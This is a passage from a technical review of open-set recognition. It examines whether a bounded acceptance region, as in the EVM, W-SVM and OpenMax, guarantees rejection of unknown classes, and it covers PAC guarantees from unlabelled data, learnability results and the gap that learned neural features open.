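The ratio tends to 1 far from the data, because the gap between the dog and the frog becomes small compared with either distance. To turn this into a bound, let g be the distance from u₁ to its nearest training example of another class. By the triangle inequality, d(s, u₂) ≤ d(s, u₁) + g. An accepted input therefore satisfies d(s, u₁) ≤ σ(d(s, u₁) + g), which gives

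d(s, u₁) ≤ σg / (1 − σ).

With g = 4, the limit is 9.33 for σ = 0.7, 36 for σ = 0.9 and 396 for σ = 0.99. In the example, the accepted region for σ = 0.7 is a disc that extends 1.65 units from the dog towards the frogs and 9.33 units in the opposite direction, so most of it is on the side with no training data.

The ratio also rejects ambiguous inputs, such as the one halfway between the dog and the frog, which the EVM's dog curve accepts. Geng and Chen criticise the rule for depending on only two examples, which makes it sensitive to outliers. If one dog among the others is mislabelled "frog", the classifier labels inputs very close to it "frog" and rejects inputs about equally far from it and the nearest correctly labelled dog. The EVM is less sensitive because each curve depends on τ examples.

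### Three comparisons on shared data

Three papers compare several of these methods on the same data. In each case, the researchers had invented at least one of the methods. Boult, for example, helped invent W-SVM, PI-SVM and the EVM, and co-wrote two of the papers.

Rudd and colleagues compared the EVM with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a Platt-calibrated SVM and W-SVM on letters, repeating the test with 20 random choices of known letters. Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared their open-set SVM with eight other methods on 22 datasets. Their method adds a term to SVM training that favours a negative bias. For two of the datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they took features from networks trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" classes had already influenced the features.

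Geng and Chen tested their own method, CD-OSR, which clusters the known classes together with a whole batch of test inputs. An input gets a known class's label if its cluster also occurs in that class. The other methods classify each input separately, so CD-OSR uses information about the unlabelled test data that they don't.

| | Rudd and colleagues | Mendes Júnior and colleagues | Geng and Chen |
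|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Letters | 22 datasets, including letters, digits, photographs and network attacks | Letters, two sets of digits, objects, faces |
| Known classes | 15 | 3, 6, 9 or 12 | 5 for digits, 10 for the others |
| Openness | 0 to 14% | About 3% (9 of 10 classes known) to 92% (3 of 1,000) | 0 to 18% for digits and objects, higher for letters and faces |
| Measure | F-measure | Four kinds of F-measure and two averages of known and unknown accuracy | F-measure |
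| Rejection threshold | Half the openness of each test | Parameters tuned with some known classes held out | Tuned with some known classes held out |
| Best result | W-SVM, slightly ahead of the EVM | Open-set SVM on most measures | CD-OSR in most settings |

These experiments all date from before 2020, so their scores are out of date, but they are still useful for judging whether a bounded region made a difference.

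### Whether the bound explains the results

The open-set SVM paper comes closest to a fair comparison, because Mendes Júnior and colleagues tuned all nine methods with held-out classes and gave them the same training and test samples. When they averaged each method's rank across the datasets, PI-SVM and the EVM were close behind the open-set SVM. The EVM guarantees a bounded region and PI-SVM does not, so the guarantee does not distinguish the leading methods from the others. W-SVM and two methods based on one-class models also guarantee a bounded region, but they are not named among the close competitors.

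Geng and Chen's results also suggest that a bound is not enough for good performance. They tested a version of W-SVM that keeps only its one-class SVMs, the part that bounds the region. On USPS, one of the digit datasets, it scored so poorly that they left it off the chart. They fixed the one-class threshold at a lenient 0.001, which may explain some of this. On faces, PI-SVM did much better than W-SVM, although only W-SVM guarantees a bound.

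A second experiment by Rudd and colleagues shows even more clearly that bounding open-space risk does not determine accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, they compared the EVM with the nearest non-outlier classifier (NNO), which accepts inputs close enough to a class mean. Both systems began with 50 known classes and grew to 200, and the test included up to 200 unknown classes. Rudd and colleagues chose both rejection thresholds by validation on the first 50 classes. The EVM was far more accurate throughout.

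However, the EVM had worked poorly with Euclidean distance on these features, so the comparison used it with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. A vector and the same vector multiplied by 1,000 have equal cosine similarity to every training example, so the EVM gives them the same probability and accepts either both or neither. The region it accepts in the original feature space is therefore a set of infinite cones. The EVM outperformed NNO, which kept Euclidean distance and accepted only points within a finite distance of its class means in the space where it measures distance.

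These results don't prove that bounding is useless, because the tests barely compare bounded with unbounded regions. In the open-set SVM paper, nearly all the ordinary one-vs-rest SVMs already had a negative bias and therefore a bounded region. The open-set SVM's better rank probably comes more from changes in the boundary near the data than from the few cases where it bounded an unbounded region.

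The unknown classes also came from the same datasets as the known ones. An unknown letter has features in much the same range as those of a known letter, so it rarely lies in the remote space that a bound excludes. None of the three papers runs a direct test, which would take RBF machines that ordinary training leaves with a positive bias, make their outputs negative only in distant regions, and include test inputs far from the data.

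### Calibration or threshold choice

In the letter test, W-SVM and the EVM stayed accurate as the number of unknown letters grew, while the Platt-calibrated SVM quickly became less accurate. The threshold, rather than the Weibull curves, may explain much of this difference. It is set to half the openness, which is only 0.072 even with all 11 unknown letters present. If the software scales the Platt probabilities to sum to 1 over the 15 known letters, the highest one is always at least 1/15, or 0.067. In that case, the Platt-calibrated SVM could never reject an input in tests with up to nine unknown letters, because the threshold would be below 0.067.

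The same threshold hurts the EVM less because its probabilities do not have to sum to 1 and can all be close to zero. A fair comparison of calibrations would use a threshold tuned for each method.

Geng and Chen tuned the thresholds of W-SVM and PI-SVM, trying values from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, and then kept them fixed as the number of unknown classes changed. On letters, these two methods matched CD-OSR below about 12% openness and fell behind it above that. The 0.1 upper limit on the thresholds may have prevented them from rejecting enough inputs. The 1-vs-set machine ran with its default settings, so its low scores are weak evidence against it.

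Sources also disagree about which of the two Weibull-calibrated SVMs is better. Their inventors' project page favours W-SVM, while *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* favours PI-SVM. Geng and Chen found that the two performed similarly on letters but very differently on faces. Which one does better seems to depend on the data and the tuning, so it is hard to establish an average gain from either kind of calibration.

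### What rejection costs on known classes

A classifier that rejects more unknown inputs usually rejects more known ones too. Tests without unknown classes should reveal this problem, because every rejection is then an error. But the letter test sets the threshold to half the openness, which is zero when no unknown letters are present. The EVM and the W-SVM's final threshold then reject nothing, so the test doesn't show how many known inputs a deployed system with a fixed threshold would wrongly reject.

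The clearest evidence comes from Geng and Chen's USPS experiments with five known digits. The distance-ratio classifier scored higher than CD-OSR when openness was above about 12% (three or more unknown digits). It scored much lower than CD-OSR with one unknown digit, and the gap was even larger with none.

The ratio rule makes such a loss likely. Between two examples of different classes, it accepts an input only within a fraction σ/(1 + σ) of the gap from either example. With σ = 0.7 this is 41%, so it rejects everything in the middle 18% of the gap, including dogs that an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier would label correctly.

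The open-set SVM paper combines known and unknown accuracy in a single number. One of its measures, harmonic normalised accuracy, is

2 / (1/A_K + 1/A_U),

where A_K is the accuracy on inputs from known classes and A_U the accuracy on inputs from unknown ones. Rejecting everything gives a score of 0, which is sensible. But a classifier with 95% accuracy on known inputs and 60% on unknown ones scores 0.74, and so does one with 70% and 77.5%. Two methods with nearly equal ranks could therefore differ greatly in how many known inputs they reject.

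### Where these methods stand in 2026

The EVM still appears in new work, mainly as an older method for comparison. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses it as a "classical" baseline for recognising gases, on features from the same neural network as the newer methods. All the methods share one set of hyperparameters, which is reasonable for comparing networks but does not ensure a good choice of τ.

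*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) keeps the Weibull curve but fits it to the largest distances between the examples of a known machine state and that state's mean. An input is labelled "unknown" if it is unusually far from its own class. The EVM's curves use distances to other classes, so a large gap between classes enlarges the EVM's accepted region but not this method's.

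Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. They combined five ways of training a neural network with five rejection rules, and tested the combinations on small CIFAR images and on ImageNet photographs. They did not test W-SVM, PI-SVM or the EVM, but two of the rejection rules, OpenMax and PostMax, also use extreme value theory. OpenMax fits a Weibull curve to the largest cosine distances from each class's mean feature vector. PostMax divides the network's class scores by one plus the length of the feature vector, then converts the highest result into a probability with a generalised Pareto distribution, another standard model for extremes.

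On the small images, the choice of rejection rule made comparatively little difference, which is a reason not to read much into old rankings on letters and digits. On ImageNet, PostMax and GHOST gave the best results for most kinds of training. PostMax gained 8.3 percentage points on the hardest test when the network was trained to put examples of other classes into an extra class. GHOST uses Gaussian distributions, while OpenMax, which did less well, uses extreme value theory. Both PostMax and GHOST take the length of the feature vector into account.

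The calibration adds little to PostMax's score in this comparison. PostMax uses one curve for all classes, and the curve never falls as the adjusted class score rises, so calibration leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, apart from ties where the curve is flat. One of the study's two main measures averages performance over all thresholds and depends only on that order, so PostMax's gain on this measure must come from dividing by the vector's length.

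## What a bounded region does not guarantee about unknown classes

In the comparisons above, classifiers with a guaranteed bounded region did not consistently handle unknown classes better than classifiers without one. Part of the reason is that the guarantee covers only inputs far from the training data. If the positive region is bounded, there is a distance R such that the classifier rejects every input farther than R from all its training examples. This holds for every unknown class and requires no examples of them. But it does not limit how many unknown inputs lie within R of a training example, or how many of those the classifier accepts.

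### Volume and probability

For a user, the important quantity is the chance that the classifier accepts an input from an unknown class. Let A be the accepted region and p the density of the unknown class. Then

P(accept) = ∫_A p(x) dx ≤ vol(A) × (highest value of p in A).

The inequality holds because p never exceeds its highest value in A. Open-space risk concerns only the volume. The density is unknown because it belongs to a class with no training examples.

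For example, a classifier with a single feature might accept everything from −2 to 2 when the dogs it was trained on fill the interval from −1 to 1. If everything outside the dogs' interval is open space, the 2013 ratio gives an open-space risk of 0.5. If raccoons follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the classifier accepts 84% of them. If lorries follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and the same standard deviation, it accepts about 6 in 10¹⁶. The open-space risk is 0.5 in both cases because the formula uses no information about either class.

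For the raccoons, the inequality gives a bound of 4 × 0.40 = 1.6, which is no help because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound becomes useful when the unknown class is spread out. If the raccoons' standard deviation were 10, the bound would be 0.16, and the classifier would accept about 15.8% of them.

A classifier with zero open-space risk can still accept unknown classes. One that accepts only the dogs' interval accepts no open space, but it still accepts 48% of the original raccoons, because those raccoons lie within that interval.

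A classifier with lower open-space risk can also accept more of an unknown class. The classifier that accepts −2 to 2 has a lower risk than one that accepts −10 to 1, which has a risk of 0.82. If the unknown class has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower-risk classifier accepts 16% of its members and the higher-risk one only 2%. The extra space that the higher-risk classifier accepts is on the side where this unknown class almost never occurs.

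If one accepted region lies entirely inside another, the smaller region can't accept more inputs from any unknown class than the larger one. Cutting pieces off a region therefore never increases the number of unknown inputs it accepts, though it may exclude new examples of the known class. When neither region contains the other, their volumes alone don't determine which accepts fewer unknown inputs.

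Some unknown classes have no density. A faulty camera might produce the same blank image every time, which puts the whole class on a single point. The inequality then doesn't apply, and the classifier accepts either every blank image or none, however small its region is.

### The same region on different scales

If unknown inputs were spread evenly over a bounded part of the feature space, the probability of one falling in a given region of that part would be proportional to the region's volume. Scheirer and colleagues assume this even spread when they apply the principle of indifference. But inputs spread evenly over a feature's values are spread unevenly over the logarithms of those values, so the assumption depends on how the features are scaled.

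Let the feature be an animal's weight in kilograms. The training dogs weigh between 1 and 10 kg, and the classifier accepts anything between 1 and 20 kg. The table shows how much of the accepted interval is open space if the designer records the weight in other ways, treating everything outside the dogs' interval as open:

| Feature | Dogs | Accepted | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight squared | 1 to 100 | 1 to 400 | 75% |
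| Weight | 1 to 10 | 1 to 20 | 53% |
| Logarithm of weight (base 10) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.30 | 23% |
| One divided by weight | 0.1 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |

Each animal's label is the same in all four rows, so the classifier's error rate on any unknown class does not change, and only the open-space risk does. Switching from kilograms to grams would leave that risk at 53%, but a nonlinear change of scale stretches some parts of the interval more than others.

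Even boundedness can depend on the scale. A classifier that accepts every weight above zero and up to 20 kg has a bounded region in kilograms, but on a logarithmic scale the region extends to minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as the weight approaches zero. A classifier that accepts everything heavier than 1 kg has an unbounded region in kilograms, but its region is bounded when measured in 1/weight, where it covers only the values between 0 and 1.

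Joseph Bertrand illustrated this difficulty in 1889 by asking how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are spread evenly around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is spread evenly along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is spread evenly over the disc. Each choice seems to treat all chords alike, and the question gives no reason to prefer one.

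The share of unknown animals that the classifier accepts also depends on how their weights are distributed. If the weights are spread evenly between 1 and 1,000 kg, it accepts 1.9% of them (19/999). If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the same range, it accepts 43% (1.30/3).

Scheirer and colleagues were aware of this difficulty. Where they assume that probability is proportional to volume, they cite Shackel's 2007 article on Bertrand's paradox and say that the problem must first be well posed. Fixing the features and a bounded region makes it well posed, in the sense that the calculation has one answer, but that is no reason to think that unknown inputs are spread evenly over those features. Scheirer and colleagues call the assumption weak, which is fair, but a designer who takes logarithms of the features before training still changes the result without learning anything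 about the unknown classes.

### Balls in many dimensions

Volume becomes an even worse guide to probability as the number of features grows. Consider a class whose features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a ball of radius 5 around the class mean:

| Number of features | Volume of the ball | Share of the class inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79 | Practically all |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 80% |
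| 100 | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |

As the number of features rises to 100, the volume of a ball of radius 5 around the mean grows enormously, while the share of members inside it falls to almost nothing. A typical member's distance from the mean is roughly the square root of the number of features, so with 100 features it is about 10.

This movement helps a ball of fixed size reject an unknown class, but new dogs move away from their own mean in the same way. A designer who wants to accept them has to enlarge the ball, and the larger ball may accept raccoons too. Suppose that both classes have the spread described above and that their means are 5 units apart in one feature and equal in all the others. With that feature alone, an interval around the dogs' mean that accepts 95% of dogs accepts about 0.1% of raccoons. With 3,780 features, a ball that accepts 95% of dogs accepts about 91%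 of raccoons. A typical dog is then 61.5 units from the dogs' mean and a typical raccoon is 61.7, so distance from that mean hardly separates them.

The density in the inequality also becomes harder to guess as the number of features grows. Halving the standard deviation of every feature doubles the class's highest density once for each feature, so the density rises by a factor of 4 with two features and about a million with 20. A small mistake about how tightly raccoons cluster can therefore make the bound on their acceptance rate useless.

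### Guarantees from unlabelled data

A bound on the error rate requires some information about the unknown classes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, get this information from unlabelled data. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee holds with high probability, up to a small error. Their motivating example is a survey of insects in freshwater samples. Scientists have labelled examples of the species of interest and new samples that contain some unknown species, which the paper calls aliens. They can often estimate the share of aliens even if they don't know which insects are aliens.

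The method needs a clean sample of known classes, an unlabelled mixture, and the share α of aliens in the mixture. It also needs an anomaly detector, which is any function that gives unusual inputs higher scores. Let F₀(u), F_a(u) and F_m(u) be the shares of known inputs, aliens and mixture inputs with a score of at most u. Because the mixture consists of known inputs and aliens,

F_m(u) = (1 − α)F₀(u) + αF_a(u).

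Solving for the aliens gives

F_a(u) = (F_m(u) − (1 − α)F₀(u)) / α.

Both quantities on the right can be estimated from the two samples, so the method can estimate how aliens score without any labelled aliens. It then picks the highest threshold at which the estimated share of missed aliens is no more than a target q.

Suppose raccoons make up 10% of the mixture, and at some threshold F₀ is 0.98 and F_m is 0.887. Then F_a is (0.887 − 0.882)/0.1 = 0.05, so rejecting everything above this threshold catches 95% of the raccoons and wrongly rejects 2% of the known inputs. But dividing by α magnifies errors in F_m. If sampling error had moved F_m to 0.892, the estimated share of missed raccoons would have doubled to 10%.

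This is why the guarantee needs so much data. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method detects at least a share 1 − q − ε of aliens if each sample contains more than

½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. To detect 90% of aliens with 95% confidence, using q = ε = 0.05, each sample must contain about 7,900 examples if half the mixture are aliens, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if a hundredth are. The formula is conservative, but small samples did cause failures in practice. In a test on artificial data with a target of 98%, the method detected an average of only 71% of aliens when the mixture contained 100 inputs and 1% of them were aliens. Such a mixture contains one alien on average.

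If the exact share is unknown, an upper limit is enough, provided that aliens do not tend to score lower than known inputs, but overestimating the share causes more false alarms. In the raccoon example, assuming a share of 20% instead of 10% would raise the estimate of missed raccoons at the same threshold from 5% to 51.5%, so the method would choose a much stricter threshold. Liu and colleagues found that overestimating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points on six standard datasets. With the correct share, the rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

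This guarantee concerns an error rate rather than the volume of the accepted region. It holds however poor the anomaly detector is, although a poor detector causes more false alarms, and it would hold even for a score that accepts an unbounded region. Liu and colleagues observe that the 1-vs-set machine, W-SVM and the distance-ratio classifier offer no direct control over the share of unknown inputs they detect.

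The guarantee requires that the aliens keep coming from the same distribution. Their share may change after training, but if the only aliens in the mixture were raccoons, the guarantee does not cover wolves that appear later. Liu and colleagues say it is also unsuitable where an adversary chooses the inputs. A classifier with a bounded region rejects both wolves and adversarial inputs if they lie beyond R.

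### Learning without any unknown examples

If there are no unlabelled unknown inputs either, assumptions have to take their place. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* replaces the missing examples with artificial ones in three steps:

1. Draw points evenly from a bounded feature space.
2. Estimate how dense the known classes are at each point relative to the artificial points.
3. Treat points where this ratio is close to zero as examples of an "unknown" class, and train a classifier with that extra class.

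The paper proves that the classifier's error approaches the best achievable error at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so quadrupling n roughly halves the gap. Spreading the artificial points evenly again applies the principle of indifference. The theorem requires that some permitted classifier separate the unknown classes from the known ones perfectly, but it does not require real unknown inputs to be spread evenly.

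Perfect separation matters because a classifier that is wrong in only 1% of the space outside the known classes may still be wrong about every raccoon, if they all lie in that 1%. Without this assumption, the paper's bound contains terms that do not shrink as n grows, including one that measures how much the real unknown inputs differ from the artificial ones. The paper lists the case without perfect separation as an open problem.

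Even with the assumption, the definition of learnability means the required number of examples can depend on the distributions, including that of the unknown classes, so a user cannot calculate it in advance. The paper also reports accuracy approaching 100% with 15,000 training examples in a test on artificial data. The unknown inputs in that test were spread evenly over the space outside the known classes, the case that best suits the method.

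### When no learner can succeed

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when out-of-distribution detection can be learned. This task is closely related to open-set recognition, and in their version the detector must also assign known inputs to their classes. They call a family of problems learnable if some algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable error, at a rate that holds for every problem in the family. They prove that a family containing all distributions is not learnable, because known and unknown inputs may overlap.

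Training data from known classes can't determine the best acceptance threshold, because it depends on where the unknown classes lie. For example, dogs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half of all test inputs are raccoons. The raccoons also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 10 in one case and 1 in another. The best rule accepts inputs below 5 in the first case and below 0.5 in the second, but the training data contain only dogs and so are the same in both. A threshold of 5 would have an error rate of 50% in the second case, compared with 31% for the best rule. The best compromise is a threshold of about 1.3, but its error rate is still about 5 percentage points above the best rule's in each case, and training on more photographs of dogs would not close this gap.

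Fang and colleagues show that learning can still be impossible even when overlap is forbidden. For fully connected neural networks, it is possible in this setting only if the feature space contains finitely many points. Digital images meet this condition, since each pixel takes one of finitely many values, but there are so many possible images that this alone is little reason to expect learning to succeed. They also show that learning is possible when, for instance, there are only finitely many candidate distributions for the known classes and a further compatibility condition holds. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

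### How separation turns distance into a guarantee

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability. They call a problem uniformly learnable if a single number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of known and unknown distributions in the family. In the non-uniform version, the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions, and the algorithm determines when to stop drawing them.

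Even the relaxed version is impossible if the only assumption is that known and unknown classes do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Raccoons might occupy the gap between any two dogs in the training data, however narrow. A learner that accepts inputs in these gaps may accept raccoons, but rejecting all of them would also mean rejecting nearly all new dogs.

Stronger assumptions change the result:

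| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fit in a region of limited diameter |
| They do not overlap, and the density of either group changes gradually | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They do not overlap, and the known inputs fill a convex region | No, with two or more features | No |
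| As in the previous row, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

The assumption in the second row is that unknown inputs are always more than r from known ones (Garov and Chaudhuri write τ for this distance). Their algorithm accepts a point only if no unknown distribution consistent with this assumption and the training data could produce it. No unknown input can lie within r of a training example, but a point farther than r from every training example might be unknown. The algorithm therefore accepts exactly the balls of radius r around the training examples, which together form the largest region with zero open-space risk under the 2014 definition.

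This assumption excludes unknown inputs from the space near the data, so zero open-space risk means zero error on unknown inputs. The remaining error is the share of new dogs outside the balls, which shrinks as more training dogs fill the dogs' region. In the earlier example with one feature, the assumption failed because the raccoons overlapped the dogs, and a classifier with zero open-space risk accepted 48% of the raccoons.

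The number of dogs required can still be very large. Suppose the features lie between 0 and 1 and r is 0.5. Divide the feature space into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within r of each other. Once a training dog falls in a cell, the classifier accepts every new dog in that cell. With K cells and n training dogs, the classifier rejects at most K/(en) of new dogs on average, where e ≈ 2.72. With two features there are 9 cells, so 67 training dogs are enough to keep the average below 5%. With ten features there are about 280 million cells, and the same guarantee requires about two billion training dogs. Real dogs probably occupy few of these cells, so fewer examples may be enough, but the bound does not guarantee it.

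The designer also cannot determine r from the training data, because r depends on classes missing from the data. If they choose a value larger than the true gap, the balls can include raccoons.

It also helps if the density changes gradually (technically, if it is Hölder continuous). If the dogs' density is 0.2 at some point and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it stays above zero for 0.2 units in every direction. Raccoons do not overlap with dogs, so none can lie that close. The higher the dogs' density at a point, the farther away any raccoon must be.

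Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible, but a designer cannot confirm such a property for classes that have not yet appeared.

### The case for boundedness as a minimal requirement

Defenders of open-space risk can reply that a finite region was never meant to guarantee accuracy. Scheirer and colleagues pair the risk with the training error and require tests on held-out classes. They present their classifier as a step towards a solution, and their basic requirement is only that a label extend a limited distance from known data.

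This reply is right about worst cases. If the accepted region is unbounded, then for any distance, an unknown class could lie entirely beyond it and still have all its members accepted, for example if they all shared one remote accepted vector. If the region is bounded, the classifier rejects every class that lies entirely beyond some fixed distance. Boundedness is therefore necessary and sufficient for rejecting every sufficiently remote class. Finite volume is not enough, because the endless narrow spike described earlier has finite volume but is unbounded.

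A classifier can have low error on a particular unknown class even if its acceptance region is unbounded. For example, a classifier that accepts everything above −2 almost never accepts a member of a class with mean −10 and standard deviation 1.

A system can combine a bounded region with an error guarantee by rejecting any input that either a bounded classifier or the threshold of Liu and colleagues rejects. The accepted region stays bounded, and the extra rejections cannot lower the share of aliens detected. The combination would cover remote inputs of any kind and nearby aliens like those in the mixture, but it would also reject every known input that either rule rejects.

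## Whether the guarantee carries over to learned features

A bounded classifier rejects every input far enough from its training data, but "far" refers to the distance between feature vectors. In current image recognition, a neural network computes these vectors by passing the image through many layers of calculations, which it learns from examples. Let g be the function that turns an input x into its feature vector g(x). If the classifier accepts the region A of the feature space, the inputs it accepts are

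g⁻¹(A) = {x : g(x) is in A}.

The preimage of A is the set of inputs that the feature mapping g sends into A. The proofs in earlier sections show that A is bounded, but its preimage also depends on g and may be unbounded. Boult and colleagues recognised this gap in 2019, judging that the earlier theory had assumed a well-behaved mapping from inputs to features.

### How remote inputs get nearby features

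The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, turns a number t into max(0, t). Suppose each input is a single number, the network is g(x) = max(0, x), and the training dogs have inputs between −3 and −1. Every training dog then has the feature 0. A classifier that accepts features from 0 to 0.1 accepts only a tiny region of feature space, but it accepts every input up to 0.1, including −1,000,000.

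One remedy would be to require that the features of any two inputs lie at least c times as far apart as the inputs themselves, for some c > 0. A region of diameter D in feature space would then have a preimage of diameter at most D/c. But such a g would have to give different inputs different features, and no continuous function that reduces the number of dimensions can do this. For example, a network might reduce a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 1,000.

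Many inputs can share the same features. As *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* explains, a ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedra (regions with flat sides) and is linear on each one. If such a network maps 150,528 image values to 1,000 features, each polyhedron has at least 149,528 independent directions in which a small change to the image changes no feature.

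Some sharing of features between inputs is desirable, since a dog should get similar features in front of a wall and in front of a hedge. A bounded region of feature space would still have a bounded preimage if the feature vector grew without limit as the input moved away from the data. This condition is weaker because it allows inputs to share features, but ordinary training does not enforce even this.

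Designers could in principle compute the preimage and inspect it. But *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes exact computation of the preimage's bounds as intractable, and approximates preimages by sampling, with guarantees that hold with high confidence. Even an exact description would not show which accepted inputs were raccoons.

Scaling the features to unit length bounds the feature space. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) does this to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It models the known classes with densities on the unit sphere proportional to exp(κp·z), where z is the scaled feature vector, p is a direction typical of the class, and κ sets how tightly the density concentrates around p.

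No two points on this sphere are more than 2 apart, so even a classifier that accepts every point has a bounded acceptance region. The CAP condition, which requires a score to stay below a bound that falls to zero with distance, also excludes almost nothing. Any non-negative score with a maximum satisfies it, because the bound can equal that maximum up to a distance of 2 and be zero beyond that.

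Before scaling, though, the vectors can be arbitrarily far apart, because scaling discards their lengths, as cosine similarity does. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by 1,000 multiplies its unscaled features by 1,000, so the scaled features stay the same. If the classifier accepts an input with nonzero features, it also accepts every positive multiple of it. Any accepted patch that the network can reach therefore has an unbounded preimage.

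A limit based on a radius r can still exclude part of the sphere. But the surface of a sphere has no volume, so the open-space ratio would have to use surface area instead.

### Pixel values already have limits

The pixel values of a real image have a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, all images of a given size lie in a cube with a volume of 1. Every classifier on a space of finite volume passes the 2019 test of finite open-space risk, so an image classifier passes even if it accepts every possible image.

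A network made of continuous operations maps the cube to a bounded set of feature vectors, so a rule that rejects everything beyond a distance R has an effect only if some image in the cube produces features beyond that distance.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) acknowledges that network activations are bounded in theory, but argues that a softmax classifier still fails to manage open-space risk. As evidence it cites "fooling images", artificial images that people cannot recognise as any particular object but that a network assigns to a known class with near certainty. These images are valid inputs inside the cube, so the finite-volume test does not exclude them.

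A stricter test could require every accepted image to lie within a distance r of a training image, but pixel distance is a poor measure of what an image shows. Brightening every pixel value of a 224-by-224 dog photograph by 0.1 moves it 38.8 units. Pasting a raccoon's face over a 50-by-50 patch, with a typical change of 0.4 in each value, moves it only 34.6 units. A radius of 35 around the original photograph would exclude the brighter dog and include the image with the raccoon's face.

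Bendale and Boult therefore argue for measuring open-space risk in feature space. They also consider adversarial images, which look almost identical to ordinary images but get the wrong label. Such an image is close to a training image in pixel space, so it does not lie in open space there. In a suitable layer of the network, it might be far from the examples of the class the network assigns it.

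Unknown inputs may also have learned features close to those of known inputs. Van den Bergh and colleagues point out that no rejection rule applied afterwards can separate known and unknown classes where their features overlap. Some methods train on images from additional classes and teach the network to give them shorter feature vectors than known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that when the additional classes resembled known ones, the vectors of those known classes also became shorter and accuracy on them fell. They call this "magnitude collapse" and did not find it on the small benchmarks, where the two groups of classes were less alike.

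### The OpenMax theorem

With OpenMax, Bendale and Boult tried to give a deep network a formal bound. OpenMax works on the activation vector, which holds the scores for the known classes from the layer just before softmax. For each class, a fitted Weibull curve converts the input's distance from the class's mean activation vector into an outlier probability, which rises from 0 to 1 as the distance grows. OpenMax uses these probabilities to reduce the α highest class scores and adds up the amounts removed to score an "unknown" class. It then applies softmax to all the scores and rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

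Their theorem states that a network extended in this way is an open-set recognition function. It covers open-space risk only "as measured in the AV feature space", where AV stands for activation vector. Even a correct proof would therefore not, in general, bound the set of inputs that map to a bounded region of that space.

The proof has three steps:

1. The outlier probability rises with distance from the class mean, so a suitable complementary weight falls with distance and can form the basis of a CAP model.
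2. OpenMax is a weighted monotonic transformation of these probabilities.
3. Bendale and Boult's 2014 theorems on combining and transforming CAP models therefore apply to the final OpenMax probabilities.

The first step is sound if the weight falls to zero, but the weights in OpenMax do not. As printed, the weight for the class with the i-th highest score is

ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × exp(−(distance/λ)^κ).

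Far from the class means, the exponential approaches zero and every weight tends to 1. OpenMax then removes almost nothing from the class scores, and the score for "unknown" tends to zero. The method is meant to do the opposite. The formula is probably a misprint, because the text describes using the Weibull probability itself, which approaches 1 with distance.

Replacing the exponential with that probability, W, gives ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α)W. Far away, ωᵢ now tends to i/α, so the top class keeps 1/α of its score. Since the original score can grow without limit, the reduced score can too.

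Take three known classes, α = 3 and the activation vector (t, −2t, −2t). Once t is large enough for W to be practically 1, the scores are as follows:

| | Dog | Frog | Bird | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | t | −2t | −2t | — |
| Weight | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | — |
| Revised score | t/3 | −4t/3 | −2t | 0 |
| Amount moved to "unknown" | 2t/3 | −2t/3 | 0 | — |

The positive amount from "dog" and the negative amount from "frog" cancel, so "unknown" has a score of zero. The probability of "dog" is about 0.99995 at t = 30 and approaches 1 as t grows, so no threshold ε below 1 bounds the region. With α = 10, the value Bendale and Boult found best, the cancellation requires only that the other scores be −t/4.

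The 2014 theorems do not cover OpenMax. They apply to scores that fall to zero with distance, including when those scores are combined by operations such as weighted sums or measured after a linear transformation. OpenMax uses a ratio of exponentials, which need not fall with distance even when its terms do, as with the nearest class mean classifier.

A real network may never produce the activation vectors in this counterexample. If the frog and bird scores stayed at zero while the dog score t grew, "unknown" would score 2t/3 and dog would score t/3, so OpenMax would reject the input. The method can therefore reject many unusual inputs even though the theorem does not hold over the whole activation space.

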